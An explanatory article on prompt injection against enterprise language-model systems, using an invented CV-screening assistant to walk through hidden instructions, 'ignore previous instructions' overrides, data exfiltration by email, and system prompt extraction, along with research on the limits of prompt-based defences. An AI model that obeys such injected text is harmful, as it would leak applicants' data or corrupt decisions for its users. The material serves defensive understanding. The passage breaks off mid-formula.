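# Prompt injection and the limits of prompt engineering as a security control in enterprise systems

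## How prompts steer an enterprise system and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. The attacker places text in the model's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the application's builder or user. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It is trained on very large collections of writing to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to carry out instructions in its input. Anyone who can get text into that input, even through an ordinary email, can therefore try to instruct the model.

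Companies use these models to answer customers, summarise contracts, write software and sort job applications. They steer the models largely by prompt engineering, which means writing and arranging a model's instructions so that it behaves as wanted, without changing the model itself. This is cheap and quick, so companies often use the same instructions as a security measure too, with rules about what the model must never reveal or do. A common view is that this manages the risk without removing it. Whether that is good enough for a given system depends on how much risk remains after the company has applied its controls (the residual risk).

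### What the model receives

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The application builds a new sequence each time it calls the model. The sequence usually starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application's builder or operator puts before every conversation. The user's message comes next, followed by whatever else the task requires, such as documents from a search, web pages, files, or the results of tools, which are ordinary software functions that the model can call.

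Assembling a prompt involves little more than pasting text together. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) built a working translation service from one fixed sentence asking for a translation, followed by the customer's text. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of later posts, Willison (2025) similarly describes retrieval-augmented generation, a common way to give a model access to documents. The application searches for passages that resemble the user's question, joins them to the question, and sends the result to the model as a single prompt.

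Take a recruiter's assistant, an invented system of a common kind. It scores CVs from 0 to 10 against a job description, and it can also read and send mail from the recruiting department's account. One morning a recruiter asks it to deal with the night's applications. By the time it scores the first of them, its input consists of these parts:

| Part of the input | Who wrote it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
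| System prompt | The company's developers | The assistant's role, the scoring scale, the criteria for the post, a rule against disclosing one candidate's details to another, a rule to treat CVs as information only |
| Tool descriptions | The company's developers | How to call the functions that read the mailbox, open an attachment and send a message |
| User message | The recruiter | A request to score the new applications and invite everyone who scores 8 or more |
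| Tool result: a mail | The applicant | A short covering note |
| Tool result: the attached CV | The applicant | Education, jobs and references, as plain text extracted from a PDF |

The mail and the CV are untrusted content, that is, text the model reads that someone outside the organisation could have written.

The assistant counts as an agent because it can act through tools. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's message, and may fetch documents or write out some reasoning. It then outputs a tool call, which is the name of a function and the values to run it with. Ordinary software runs the function, the result is added to the model's input, and the loop begins again. The recruiter's assistant calls a tool to read the mailbox on one pass, calls another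 to open the CV on the next, and later produces a score and perhaps an invitation. Once the first email has been read, a stranger's words are in the same input sequence as the company's rules, and everything the model outputs from then on depends on both.

Conventional programs receive different kinds of input through separate channels. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent holds everything in one memory, where only textual separators mark the start of each part. Builders still intend some parts to have more authority than others. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of the field, summarises the ranking that several vendors publish: the developer's prompt and most tool descriptions have high authority, the end user's message has medium authority, and tool outputs, retrieved documents and uploaded files have none. Some model makers train their models to follow such a ranking,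 known as an instruction hierarchy. The ranking describes intended behaviour, so whether a model follows it has to be measured.

### A CV with a hidden instruction

Suppose an applicant adds a line of white text on a white background at the foot of a CV. A person reading the page cannot see it, but the software that extracts text from the PDF ignores colour, so the model receives the line along with the applicant's schools and jobs. The line begins "ignore previous instructions" and tells the model to approve the candidate. If the attack works, the assistant gives the applicant a high score and sends an invitation, because the recruiter asked it to invite high scorers. The applicant has not broken into any system, and the invitation looks like any other in the mailbox.

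The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the example of a recruiter and a doctored CV to explain prompt injection. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that researchers at Duke University and elsewhere found hidden text aimed at AI screening in about 1% of 200,000 real CVs. The researchers chose not to test whether the text had worked, for ethical reasons.

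How much the applicant can gain depends on what the assistant can do. If it only prints scores, it can at worst produce a bad shortlist. If it can also use email, a different hidden line could instruct it to gather the other applicants' CVs and send them to an outside address, which would be a personal data breach committed from the company's own account. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to estimate the possible harm by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the system's tools.

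An instruction can be a prompt injection whether or not it is hidden. White type helps an attacker hide an instruction in a CV from a recruiter, but the model also reads instructions in black type, and there is no need to hide them if no person opens the CV before the software scores it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) therefore records whether an instruction is visible separately from whether a person who saw it could understand it. For example, a visible instruction can be written in an encoding that the model can decode but the recruiter cannot.

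### Kinds of attack and who carries them out

Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the set of data segments (documents, tool results, web pages, stored memories). An injection inserts the attacker's text x into u or a segment of d, in a form that makes the model treat x as a high-authority instruction.

If x goes into u, the injection is direct, and the attacker is the application's user. Anyone could attack a public chatbot this way, but only an employee could attack the recruiter's assistant. For example, a recruiter might type a message meant to cancel the confidentiality rule in order to see the file of a colleague's candidate. The harm is limited to whatever the application can reach but its user should not.

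Indirect injection places the attacker's instructions in data that the model reads. The attacker needs no account and may never see the application, and the victim is often the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) lists the routes. An attacker can plant text on a web page or in a code repository for a search to retrieve, or email it to an assistant that reads the inbox. A short instruction can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The possible harms it lists include data theft, fraud, slanted summaries, denial of service, and a worm that spreads when a mail assistant reads an infected message and sends copies onward. People who plant such text are not always criminals. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) quotes a London consultant who put instructions in his own CV and reasoned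 that if agencies may use AI to screen applicants, he may respond in kind.

Some attacks fall between direct and indirect injection. An attacker can trick a user into copying a passage from a website and pasting it into a chat, so the attacker's text arrives in the user's own message. The vendors' ranking allows for this by giving no authority to text quoted inside a user message, but that works only if the model can tell where the quotation starts and stops.

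No list of forbidden sentences can define an injection, because whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user asked for. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to an address. If the user wanted a summary, that request is just content to report, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Covering letters often contain similar requests, such as to reply to a private address or contact a referee. The recruiter's assistant should act on some of them, depending on what the recruiter asked for and what company policy allows.

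The mechanism also works without malicious intent. Willison describes a developer's demo chatbot that began answering as a gerbil when asked about the meaning of life. Its search had retrieved release notes for a piece of software, and the notes included a sample prompt telling a model to pretend to be a gerbil.

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model break its own safety rules, for instance by producing content that its maker trained it to refuse. Willison considers the usual result an embarrassing screenshot and the worst case, in theory, real help with a crime. He calls an attack prompt injection only if an application has combined trusted and untrusted text. Damianakis and Psounis similarly require a system prompt or user instruction for the attack to override. The categories overlap because many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where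 an injection can override them. The distinction matters to buyers of security products because a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a bedtime story but let through a polite request to forward the latest sales figures, which contains nothing that a safety filter would flag as dangerous.

System prompt extraction is usually a form of injection in which the attacker tries to read the company's instructions. The attacker may be a competitor, a curious user or someone preparing a further attack. Willison remarked in 2022 that a carefully written prompt could be a start-up's main commercial secret. An attacker who extracted the prompt from the recruiter's assistant would learn the scoring criteria, which later applicants could tailor their CVs to, and the exact wording of the rules a later injection has to overcome. The attacker would also obtain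 any password a developer had left in the prompt.

Some manipulation contains no instruction. An applicant can invent a degree, or falsely state in a covering note that the head of recruitment has already approved them. Fortune (2024) described the "white font" trick, in which applicants copy keywords from the job advertisement into the CV in tiny white letters to influence the screening software. A model that ignored every command in a CV would still take false statements into account, because its task is to weigh what CVs contain. Wang and colleagues note that agents often have to base their actions on what they find while working, and that attackers can corrupt an agent's reasoning through those findings. The attacker and the stakes are the same as in indirect injection, but the remedy is to check the facts. Published counts do not always distinguish between the two. The 1% of CVs that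 Kingery reports, for example, includes hidden keywords as well as hidden commands.

### Where the name and the first reports came from

Preamble, a small AI security company, sent OpenAI the earliest known report of prompt injection on 3 May 2022. It had found that a plain sentence from a user could override the instructions given to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Preamble originally called this "command injection" and made its report public on 22 September 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022) gives the same order of events in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group.

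Preamble's staff also contributed to *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), which appeared that September. The researchers wrote 40 prompts that set a classification task and then told the model to ignore the previous instructions and give a wrong label. In their GPT-3 example, the model rated the wrong label more likely than the right one by nearly 14%. They also tried the prompts on three smaller BERT-family models, but those fill in a missing word and do not follow instructions in the usual sense, so only the GPT-3 result is relevant to later systems.

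On 11 September Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, told to translate a sentence into French, instead followed the instruction in the sentence and printed a taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and that it must not follow them. GPT-3 printed the taunt again. The warning was an early test of what is now called a prompt-level defence, which relies only on the wording, marking or ordering of text within the prompt.

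Willison named the attack "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with SQL injection, in which a malicious entry in a web form becomes part of a database command. Sending the command and the data separately reliably prevents SQL injection. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but said in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs. The Record reported that the NCSC has since called the comparison dangerous because the two attacks need different defences.

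*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) divided attacks on GPT-3 into goal hijacking, which replaces the task, and prompt leaking, which extracts the instructions. It showed that simple handwritten inputs achieved both. All this work assumed that the attacker typed directly into the model. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that don't require such direct access. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read the web page a user had open and would follow instructions on that page that were hidden from the user.

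### How tests measure an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal, as decided by a person or an automated judge. Counting scenarios instead of attempts changes the rate a great deal. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct attack texts in two public contests succeeded. But if an attacker made 100 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time.

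A fixed attack is one written before the defence under test and not changed in response to it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises after seeing how the defended system responds. In the notation above, a test with fixed attacks estimates the probability of success for texts x chosen in advance, while an adaptive attacker searches for the x that makes success most probable. A low success rate for fixed attacks therefore sets no upper limit on the success rate of adaptive attacks.

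Rates from different test collections are not directly comparable, even when both collections use fixed attacks. Chang and colleagues sorted nine collections by the properties of their attacks and found that most covered a small part of the possible range. All nine combined still had no test case for 13% of the pairings of attack properties.

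## Document reviews: what prompts are said to achieve as a risk control

Several companies that sell language models tell their customers that good prompts reduce risk but do not eliminate it. Researchers have made hundreds of more specific claims about what prompts can do, and governments have begun to ask for system prompts as evidence of how a product behaves.

### The claim in vendors' documentation

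Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* is a guide for developers using its Claude models. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The guide recommends telling the model that it may answer "I don't know", having it copy relevant quotations from a long document before it starts work, and making it withdraw any claim it cannot support with a quotation. In the October 2025 version, Anthropic added that these techniques "significantly reduce hallucinations" but "don't eliminate them entirely", and told readers to check critical information themselves.

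Microsoft's *Safety system messages* recommends limiting harmful output with system prompts that set boundaries and tell the model how to refuse a request. It calls these prompts "not a complete safety solution" because adversarial prompting can bypass or weaken them. It also warns that rules that are too broad or too strict can make a product less useful.

Google is the most favourable to prompts. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* reports that in the company's own tests, well-written instructions were often better at producing safe outputs than safety filters, which are separate programs that block harmful text, but it gives no figures. It also describes the filters as the barrier against "motivated attack". Google Cloud's overview of its safety tools says that system instructions "can be highly effective", but that the model may not follow them and motivated attackers may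 still succeed.

OpenAI gives different advice for mistakes and for attacks. Its *Safety in building agents* recommends a stronger prompt, with documented company policies and clear examples, as the best remedy for an agent that misunderstands a request and offers a refund it should not. Its advice against prompt injection is mostly about system design. Developers should keep untrusted text out of the high-priority developer message, pass only fixed fields from one step to the next, and have users approve every tool call. Structured outputs and isolation are stronger measures than a change of wording, but OpenAI says even they "don't fully remove" the risk. A separate OpenAI article on designing agents to resist injection advises limiting the damage in case some attacks succeed.

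Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* includes a sample rule that the model should treat instructions inside retrieved content as information to report, not as commands. The rule is much like the one in the recruiter's assistant. Anthropic recommends combining it with narrow permissions, a second model that screens tool results, and tests with hostile documents. The document does not say how much of the protection comes from the rule.

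These pages are good evidence of what vendors advise, but none of them reports failure rates with and without the recommended wording. The caveats that some risk remains are not measurements either. Vendors can add them easily, and they may protect vendors from blame later.

### Accidental errors and attacks

A claim that a prompt manages risk can mean that the prompt makes accidental errors rarer or that it makes attacks less likely to succeed, and these two meanings need different evidence.

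Let f(x) be the probability that a system fails on input x. A company can estimate the average of f(x) over its ordinary inputs by testing the system on a random sample of them. As long as next month's inputs resemble this month's, the company can predict the number of failures by multiplying that average by the number of inputs. It can then decide whether that number is acceptable, or pay someone to check the outputs.

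An attacker, by contrast, looks for the inputs with the highest f(x). Ordinary users may never write anything like them, so those inputs have almost no weight in the average.

Suppose the recruiter's assistant handles 5,000 applications a month, and that a failure is a reply that discloses another candidate's details. The developers add a confidentiality rule to the system prompt. An attacker has meanwhile found a sentence that usually makes the assistant disclose the details. All the numbers are invented:

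| Application | Failure rate without the rule | Failure rate with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 0.2% |
| Contains the attacker's sentence | 95% | 90% |

The rule is worth having because it cuts the expected number of accidental disclosures from 100 a month to 10, but an attacker who uses the sentence still succeeds nine times out of ten. If one of the 5,000 applications contains the sentence, the expected failure rate for the month rises from 0.20% to 0.22%, which nobody would notice amid the usual variation. If the sentence spreads online and 50 applicants use it, the company can expect 45 disclosures from those applications and about 10 from all the others.

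More testing of the same kind would not help. Suppose a better rule produced no failures in 3,000 ordinary applications. The company could be about 95% confident that the failure rate on such applications was below 0.1%, because a system with a 0.1% failure rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The company would still not know how the system responds to the attacker's sentence unless the sample happened to contain it.

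Attackers also choose which failure to cause. An accidental disclosure might send one candidate's phone number to another, while an attacker would ask for the most valuable data within reach. Microsoft partly accounts for this by advising developers to test with both benign and adversarial prompts, and to choose the wording that prevents the most severe failures over the wording that fails least often. However, the attacks in a prepared test set are fixed and don't adapt as an attacker can.

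A prompt could still manage the risk of attack in a weaker sense, by making a sentence that works as an attack much harder to find. To show this, a tester has to measure how much effort an attack takes, which can't be inferred from the average failure rate on ordinary inputs.

### Where prompts help

Speed is one of the main advantages of prompts. A developer can change a product's behaviour at once by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes how OpenAI edited the system prompt to quickly reduce excessive flattery by its GPT-4o model in 2025. xAI edited the system prompt of its Grok chatbot several times in one week in July 2025. That month Grok also produced racist and hateful posts, which xAI blamed on unauthorised changes to the system prompt. An edit can make a product worse just as quickly, so a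 company needs to control who can edit the prompt.

Prompts are also a convenient place for rules specific to one business or task. A recruiting department, for example, can write new criteria for each post without help from a machine-learning specialist. In *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering*, Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a prompt as a work specification that covers the goal, the context, the constraints, the checks on the answer and when to involve a person. A reviewer can read such a document and object to it. They add that a clear prompt can still produce a wrong answer, so someone has to verify the result. Some popular techniques also have little effect. Loweimi and colleagues cite a test of 162 personas on 2,410 factual questions, in which giving the model a persona, such as telling it to act as an expert, did not improve accuracy.

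### A review of 287 papers

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) is the widest survey of what researchers claim prompts can achieve. It was presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The survey covers "system-level instructions", which are mainly system prompts but include other instructions that persist across conversations, outrank other text or settle conflicts between prompts.

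The reviewers searched Scopus in December 2025 for work published since 2022 and found 923 records. After removing duplicates and items that were not articles, they screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287. From each paper they extracted explicit claims about what the prompt instructions are meant to do or actually achieve. They coded each claim for one or more goals and labelled whether it describes the instructions as furthering or hindering them. They then grouped the codes under eight broader goals, six about the system's behaviour and two (implementation and auditability) about the prompt as a document.

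Adding up the counts that Neumann and colleagues give for each code produces the totals below. A claim with several codes counts several times.

| Goal | What the instructions are meant to achieve | Furthering | Hindering | Share furthering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Fit the model to a domain, role or policy | 560 | 54 | 91% |
| Performance | Improve accuracy or quality | 287 | 81 | 78% |
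| Implementation | Find good ways to write and maintain prompts | 198 | 61 | 76% |
| Accessibility | Let non-specialists control the model | 52 | 17 | 75% |
| Alignment | Make behaviour match stakeholders' goals and values | 149 | 75 | 67% |
| Auditability | Make prompts open to inspection and evaluation | 91 | 74 | 55% |
| Security | Protect the system, or the prompt itself | 105 | 148 | 42% |
| Stability | Keep behaviour consistent and predictable | 99 | 172 | 37% |

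Researchers largely agree that prompts can change what a model does. Neumann and colleagues quote a study in which strongly worded system prompts brought the rate of a misaligned behaviour to "nearly (but not exactly)" 0% or 100%, depending on whether they discouraged or encouraged it. Other papers report fewer unsafe outputs when the prompt states explicit values, or better adherence to a company's policies. Researchers disagree about whether the change is dependable, as a security control needs to be.

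Some papers report that ranking instructions helps keep behaviour consistent, even across different domains or in long interactions. Others report that models resolve conflicts between instructions with only moderate accuracy, and sometimes follow the lower-ranked instruction more reliably than the higher one. A prompt's effects can also fade over a long conversation or change with the order of the rules. Claims about whether models follow the intended ranking split almost evenly, with 45 coded as furthering and 42 as hindering. Critical claims made up 72 of the 84 that directly addressed whether a prompt's effects stay stable across contexts and over time, and 52 of the 53 on whether models respond uniformly to different phrasings of an instruction.

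Of 56 coded claims about using system prompts to protect a system from threats, 47 were supportive, while 62 of the 69 claims about resistance to jailbreaks were critical. These findings can both be true, because a defensive prompt may stop many of the attacks in a test and still fail against a user who keeps trying. The papers also disagree about whether prompts can be kept secret. Some report that defensive wording or other protection prevents most leaks, while others report extracting system prompts from many models at a high rate, even where filters were in place. The 42% in the table does not measure how well defensive prompts work, because some of the critical claims concern a different problem, in which an attacker writes the system prompt and uses it to make the model misbehave.

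The review contains little direct evidence on prompt injection. Only six coded claims concern protection against it, two supportive and four critical. This is probably partly because the search terms covered system prompts, evaluations of instruction following, and prompt policy or governance, but not "injection" or "jailbreak". The search would have missed a paper on injection unless its title or abstract used one of the other terms.

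The totals are also a poor guide to who is right, because a careful experiment and a passing remark can each supply one claim, and authors who propose a prompting method have a reason to report that it works. The two annotators tried out the procedure on ten papers each and then divided the rest between them, so most papers had a single coder, although the two discussed difficult cases. Neumann and colleagues did not analyse how claims changed over time, and claims about models from 2022 may not hold for later ones. A review of this kind can establish which claims researchers make and where they disagree, but not how often a particular rule fails in a particular product.

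### The "false sense of control"

Neumann and colleagues are mainly worried about people who treat the text of a prompt as proof of how a system behaves. Such people assume that they can tell from the prompt what the system is meant to do and that they can predict what it will do. The review concludes that neither assumption holds reliably, and that relying on them creates a "false sense of control".

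The first assumption is doubtful because a prompt is often one of several layers. The model's maker, the company that builds the product and the customer who deploys it may all add instructions, and none of them may see the full set. Any of them can also change their part later. Conflicting evidence on stability weakens the second assumption. People read a rule with a shared understanding of duty and intent, whereas a model's response to the same words depends on its training and the rest of its input.

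An auditor might ask how the recruiter's assistant protects candidates' data, and the company might produce the system prompt with its confidentiality rule. Even if the rule is sensible, the auditor would not know how often a hidden line in a CV overrides it. Neumann and colleagues call this a "compliance illusion". They also expect that, because prompts are so easy to write, organisations will use them for more and more purposes without checking that they work for each one.

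Prompts may still be useful, but reading one is a poor substitute for testing the system. Neumann and colleagues say that more capable models alone will not solve the problem. That is right in the sense that a prompt will never be a record of how the system behaves, although it would be a better guide to that behaviour if the model followed instructions more reliably.

### Two policies that rely on prompts

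To see whether policymakers make these assumptions, Neumann and colleagues screened about 300 government and policy documents, read 54 in full and found eight that discussed system-level instructions in substance. In the two cases they examined closely, the text of a system prompt has an official role as evidence, though neither case is mainly about prompt injection.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires US federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors may meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed guidance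 that December in a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the memorandum as in force since 11 March 2026 and due to lapse on 11 December 2027.

Jakub Kraus reports in the online magazine Lawfare that, for some uses, agencies may ask vendors for further documentation on system prompts, safety filters and bias evaluations. Neumann and colleagues point out that the memorandum mentions system prompts under three of the four headings for these requests, but not under model evaluations. They take this as a sign that its drafters thought inspecting the wording was enough. The criticism is fair for claims about output, since a neutral-sounding prompt does not make a model's answers neutral or true. It is weaker on whether a developer deliberately wrote a partisan instruction into the prompt,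 because the prompt is direct evidence of that. An evaluation of the finished product would also capture the prompt's effects, even if it did not mention them, provided the vendor tested the product with its usual prompt. Hickok (2026), also in Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps model providers comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, which could pose systemic risks. Providers who follow it write a specification that lists the model's intended principles, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. Model evaluators should receive this specification so they can compare what the provider intended with what the model does.

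The code therefore links the prompt to testing more directly than the American rules do. According to Neumann and colleagues, it does not address whether the prompt's effects are stable or cover the instructions that other companies add further down the supply chain. It also does not require providers to log changes or repeat an evaluation after editing the prompt. The ease of editing that makes prompts attractive can therefore make an evaluation out of date within a day.

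Neumann and colleagues recommend that organisations record each version of a prompt and the reason for the change, test the combined effect of all the layers, and set a standard that the system must meet before release. Few organisations have established routines for this. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda based on a software engineering workshop, lists how to govern prompt-based development as an open question. Among the eight policy documents, a draft guide from Singapore comes closest to calling for evidence of how a system behaves, because it proposes tests of how system prompts affect data disclosure and excessive filtering.

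## Theory: why text that steers a model can be countermanded by other text

A rule in a system prompt works by making some outputs more likely and others less likely. A line hidden in a CV works the same way, and ordinary language models have no mechanism that ensures the rule prevails. Several research groups have tried to turn this observation into proofs. The proofs establish less than some of the papers' titles suggest, but they help explain why no wording of a rule is guaranteed to work.

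### One sequence, one calculation

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This loop produces every score, refusal and call to the mail tool.

The model's first step is to replace each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so "approve" enters the model as the same numbers whether it comes from the company's rule or the applicant's hidden line. Later steps add information about context, mainly through attention, which updates the numbers at one position using a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum into a trusted part T and an untrusted part U. In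 simplified notation:

update at position c = Σ(j in T) a(c,j)·v(j) + Σ(j in U) a(c,j)·v(j)

Here v(j) is the information at position j, and a(c,j) is the weight it receives. If every weight on U were zero, the CV could not affect the output, so the assistant could not score it. A useful assistant's next tool call must therefore depend on the applicant's words.

The labels that mark where each part of the input starts are tokens too. Pant and colleagues point out that an attacker can copy a label into a document, where it has the same embedding as a genuine one. Developers can strip reserved labels from untrusted text before the model reads it. The remaining labels are then accurate, but they help only if the model has learned how to treat the text that follows each one.

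Models learn this preference from examples in which they are rewarded for prioritizing the system prompt, and it carries over to new inputs to some degree. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that instruction hierarchies reduce the risk of injection without eliminating it, and notes that researchers have tested them mainly on models outside deployed agents. An operating system, by contrast, protects files with separate code that checks the user's permissions on every request, and no phrasing of the request changes the result.

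### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. Suppose the recruiting department has a web page for looking up a candidate's score, and the developer builds each command by joining strings:

```
"SELECT score FROM candidates WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

This works for Smith. If someone enters O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the quoted name early, and the database returns an error because it tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker can exploit the same flaw by typing an apostrophe followed by a command.

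A parameterised query sends the command and the value separately:

```
SELECT score FROM candidates WHERE surname = ?
value: O'Brien
```

The question mark reserves a place for a value. The structure of the command is already fixed, so the database can only compare whatever arrives there with the surnames it holds. The developer therefore does not need to predict what attackers will type.

This remedy depends on a formal grammar that defines what counts as a command, and on a database engine that handles commands and values differently. A language model has neither. Developers can send the system prompt and the CV in separate fields, but the model processes both as a single sequence. The assistant also has to interpret the CV, because the CV's meaning is supposed to change the score, whereas a database can store the name O'Brien without interpreting it.

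In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the NCSC in December 2025, David C argues that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Training a model to prioritise instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

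Models can distinguish instructions from data to some extent. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Using activations from several layers into the model, the classifiers could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens, even on prompts designed to rule out easy clues. The model had inferred the distinction from context, so an attacker who can write part of that context can try to make the model infer it wrongly.

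### The confused deputy

In computer security, a deputy is a program that acts on other people's behalf using its own permissions. Suppose a company's print server can read every file, and a clerk who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the server to print it. If the server checks only its own permissions, it prints the file. This makes it a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer permissions gets to misuse its own.

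Developers can fix the print server by making it check the clerk's permissions before it opens a file. This works because the server can identify who sent each request.

The recruiter's assistant is in a similar position because it can read the department's mail, which the applicant cannot. But the recruiter's message and the applicant's hidden line both contribute to the assistant's next tool call, and the call doesn't reliably record which of them caused it. David C therefore calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should try to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and should consider not using a language model if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C also relays a rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, which restores part of the classical remedy in ordinary software.

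### The attacker's problem and the separation score

Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's problem as a search for the text with the highest probability of success:

sup over x in V^k of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = true], with R drawn from LLM(T(C, x))

The attacker's text x consists of k tokens from the vocabulary V. T(C, x) is the model's input after the attacker inserts x into the context C, R is the response, and JUDGE is a fixed test of whether R achieves the attacker's objective O. "Sup" (supremum) means the highest probability that any choice of x can reach or approach. The definition assumes that the attacker cannot see inside the model and knows what kind of system prompt it has, but not the exact wording.

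With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, so no tester can try them all. An attacker can't either, but doesn't have to search at random, because successful injections reuse a fairly small number of techniques. The formula does not determine the maximum for a particular system, which could be close to 0 or close to 1.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measure an average instead. They treat a model as a function g(s, d) of an instruction s and data d, and place an extra instruction x, the probe, in either part. The separation score is the average difference D between the two resulting distributions of output:

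sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

A model that joined its two inputs and ignored the boundary would score 0, because moving the probe would change nothing. The full score is impractical to compute, so a practical version uses probes whose answers contain a telltale word. In one test, the model has to judge the sentiment of a passage that also asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the passage. Among the probes that produce the telltale word when placed in the instructions, the practical score is the share that do not produce it when placed in the data.

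Nine models from 2024 or earlier scored between 13% and 73% on 9,160 such tests. Larger and newer models did no better than others in the same family. Choosing the best of several prompt templates raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, but raised the average of the seven open models only from 37.5% to 52.6%. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it was used to help write the test material, and even with the best prompt it still followed the probe in roughly 400 cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, raised the open models' average to 95.5%. However, when they were supposed to carry out the probes, they did so only 50.0% of the time, down from 67.8%.

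These scores are now out of date. The definition is still useful, but it has two limitations as a measure of security. Like any average over fixed tests, it sets no limit on how often the best attack succeeds. It also does not distinguish between two ways of avoiding the telltale word. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that a model can process the injected text as data, as it should, or ignore it altogether. A recruiter's assistant that skipped every sentence resembling a command would score well, but its summary might omit an applicant's request to contact a referee before Friday.

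### How far a prompt can move a model

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) apply control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots, to prompting. The existing text x₀ is the state of the system, the prompt u is the control input, and y is the output. The reachable set R^k(x₀) contains every output that some prompt of at most k tokens can produce. A model is "k-ε controllable" on a collection of texts and target outputs if

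Pr[ y is not in R^k(x₀) ] ≤ ε

The researchers tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b by searching for short prompts to place before passages from Wikipedia. Prompts of up to ten tokens could make the correct next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens the model had originally rated most likely, prompts of that length could do the same at least 85% of the time. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

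A developer therefore cannot assume that an attacker is unable to produce an output just because it is improbable under normal conditions. The experiment is only indirect evidence about attacks, though. The models date from 2023, the target was a single token and not a complete tool call, and the model always chose its most likely token. The search used information from inside the model, which an applicant would not have. The prompts also came before the text, where a system prompt goes, while an injection usually comes later. The experiment does show how strongly a few tokens can steer a model, which is also why prompt engineering works.

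Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask how much text it takes to bring out behaviour that training has made rare. They describe the model's output distribution P as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

The weight α may be tiny, but it is greater than zero. Each sentence typical of P₋ is evidence for that component, so the model gives P₋ more weight when it continues the text. The parameter β sets a minimum for how well a sentence distinguishes the components on average, measured as the expected logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The researchers prove that some prompt of about

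(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad component's guaranteed level of misbehaviour.

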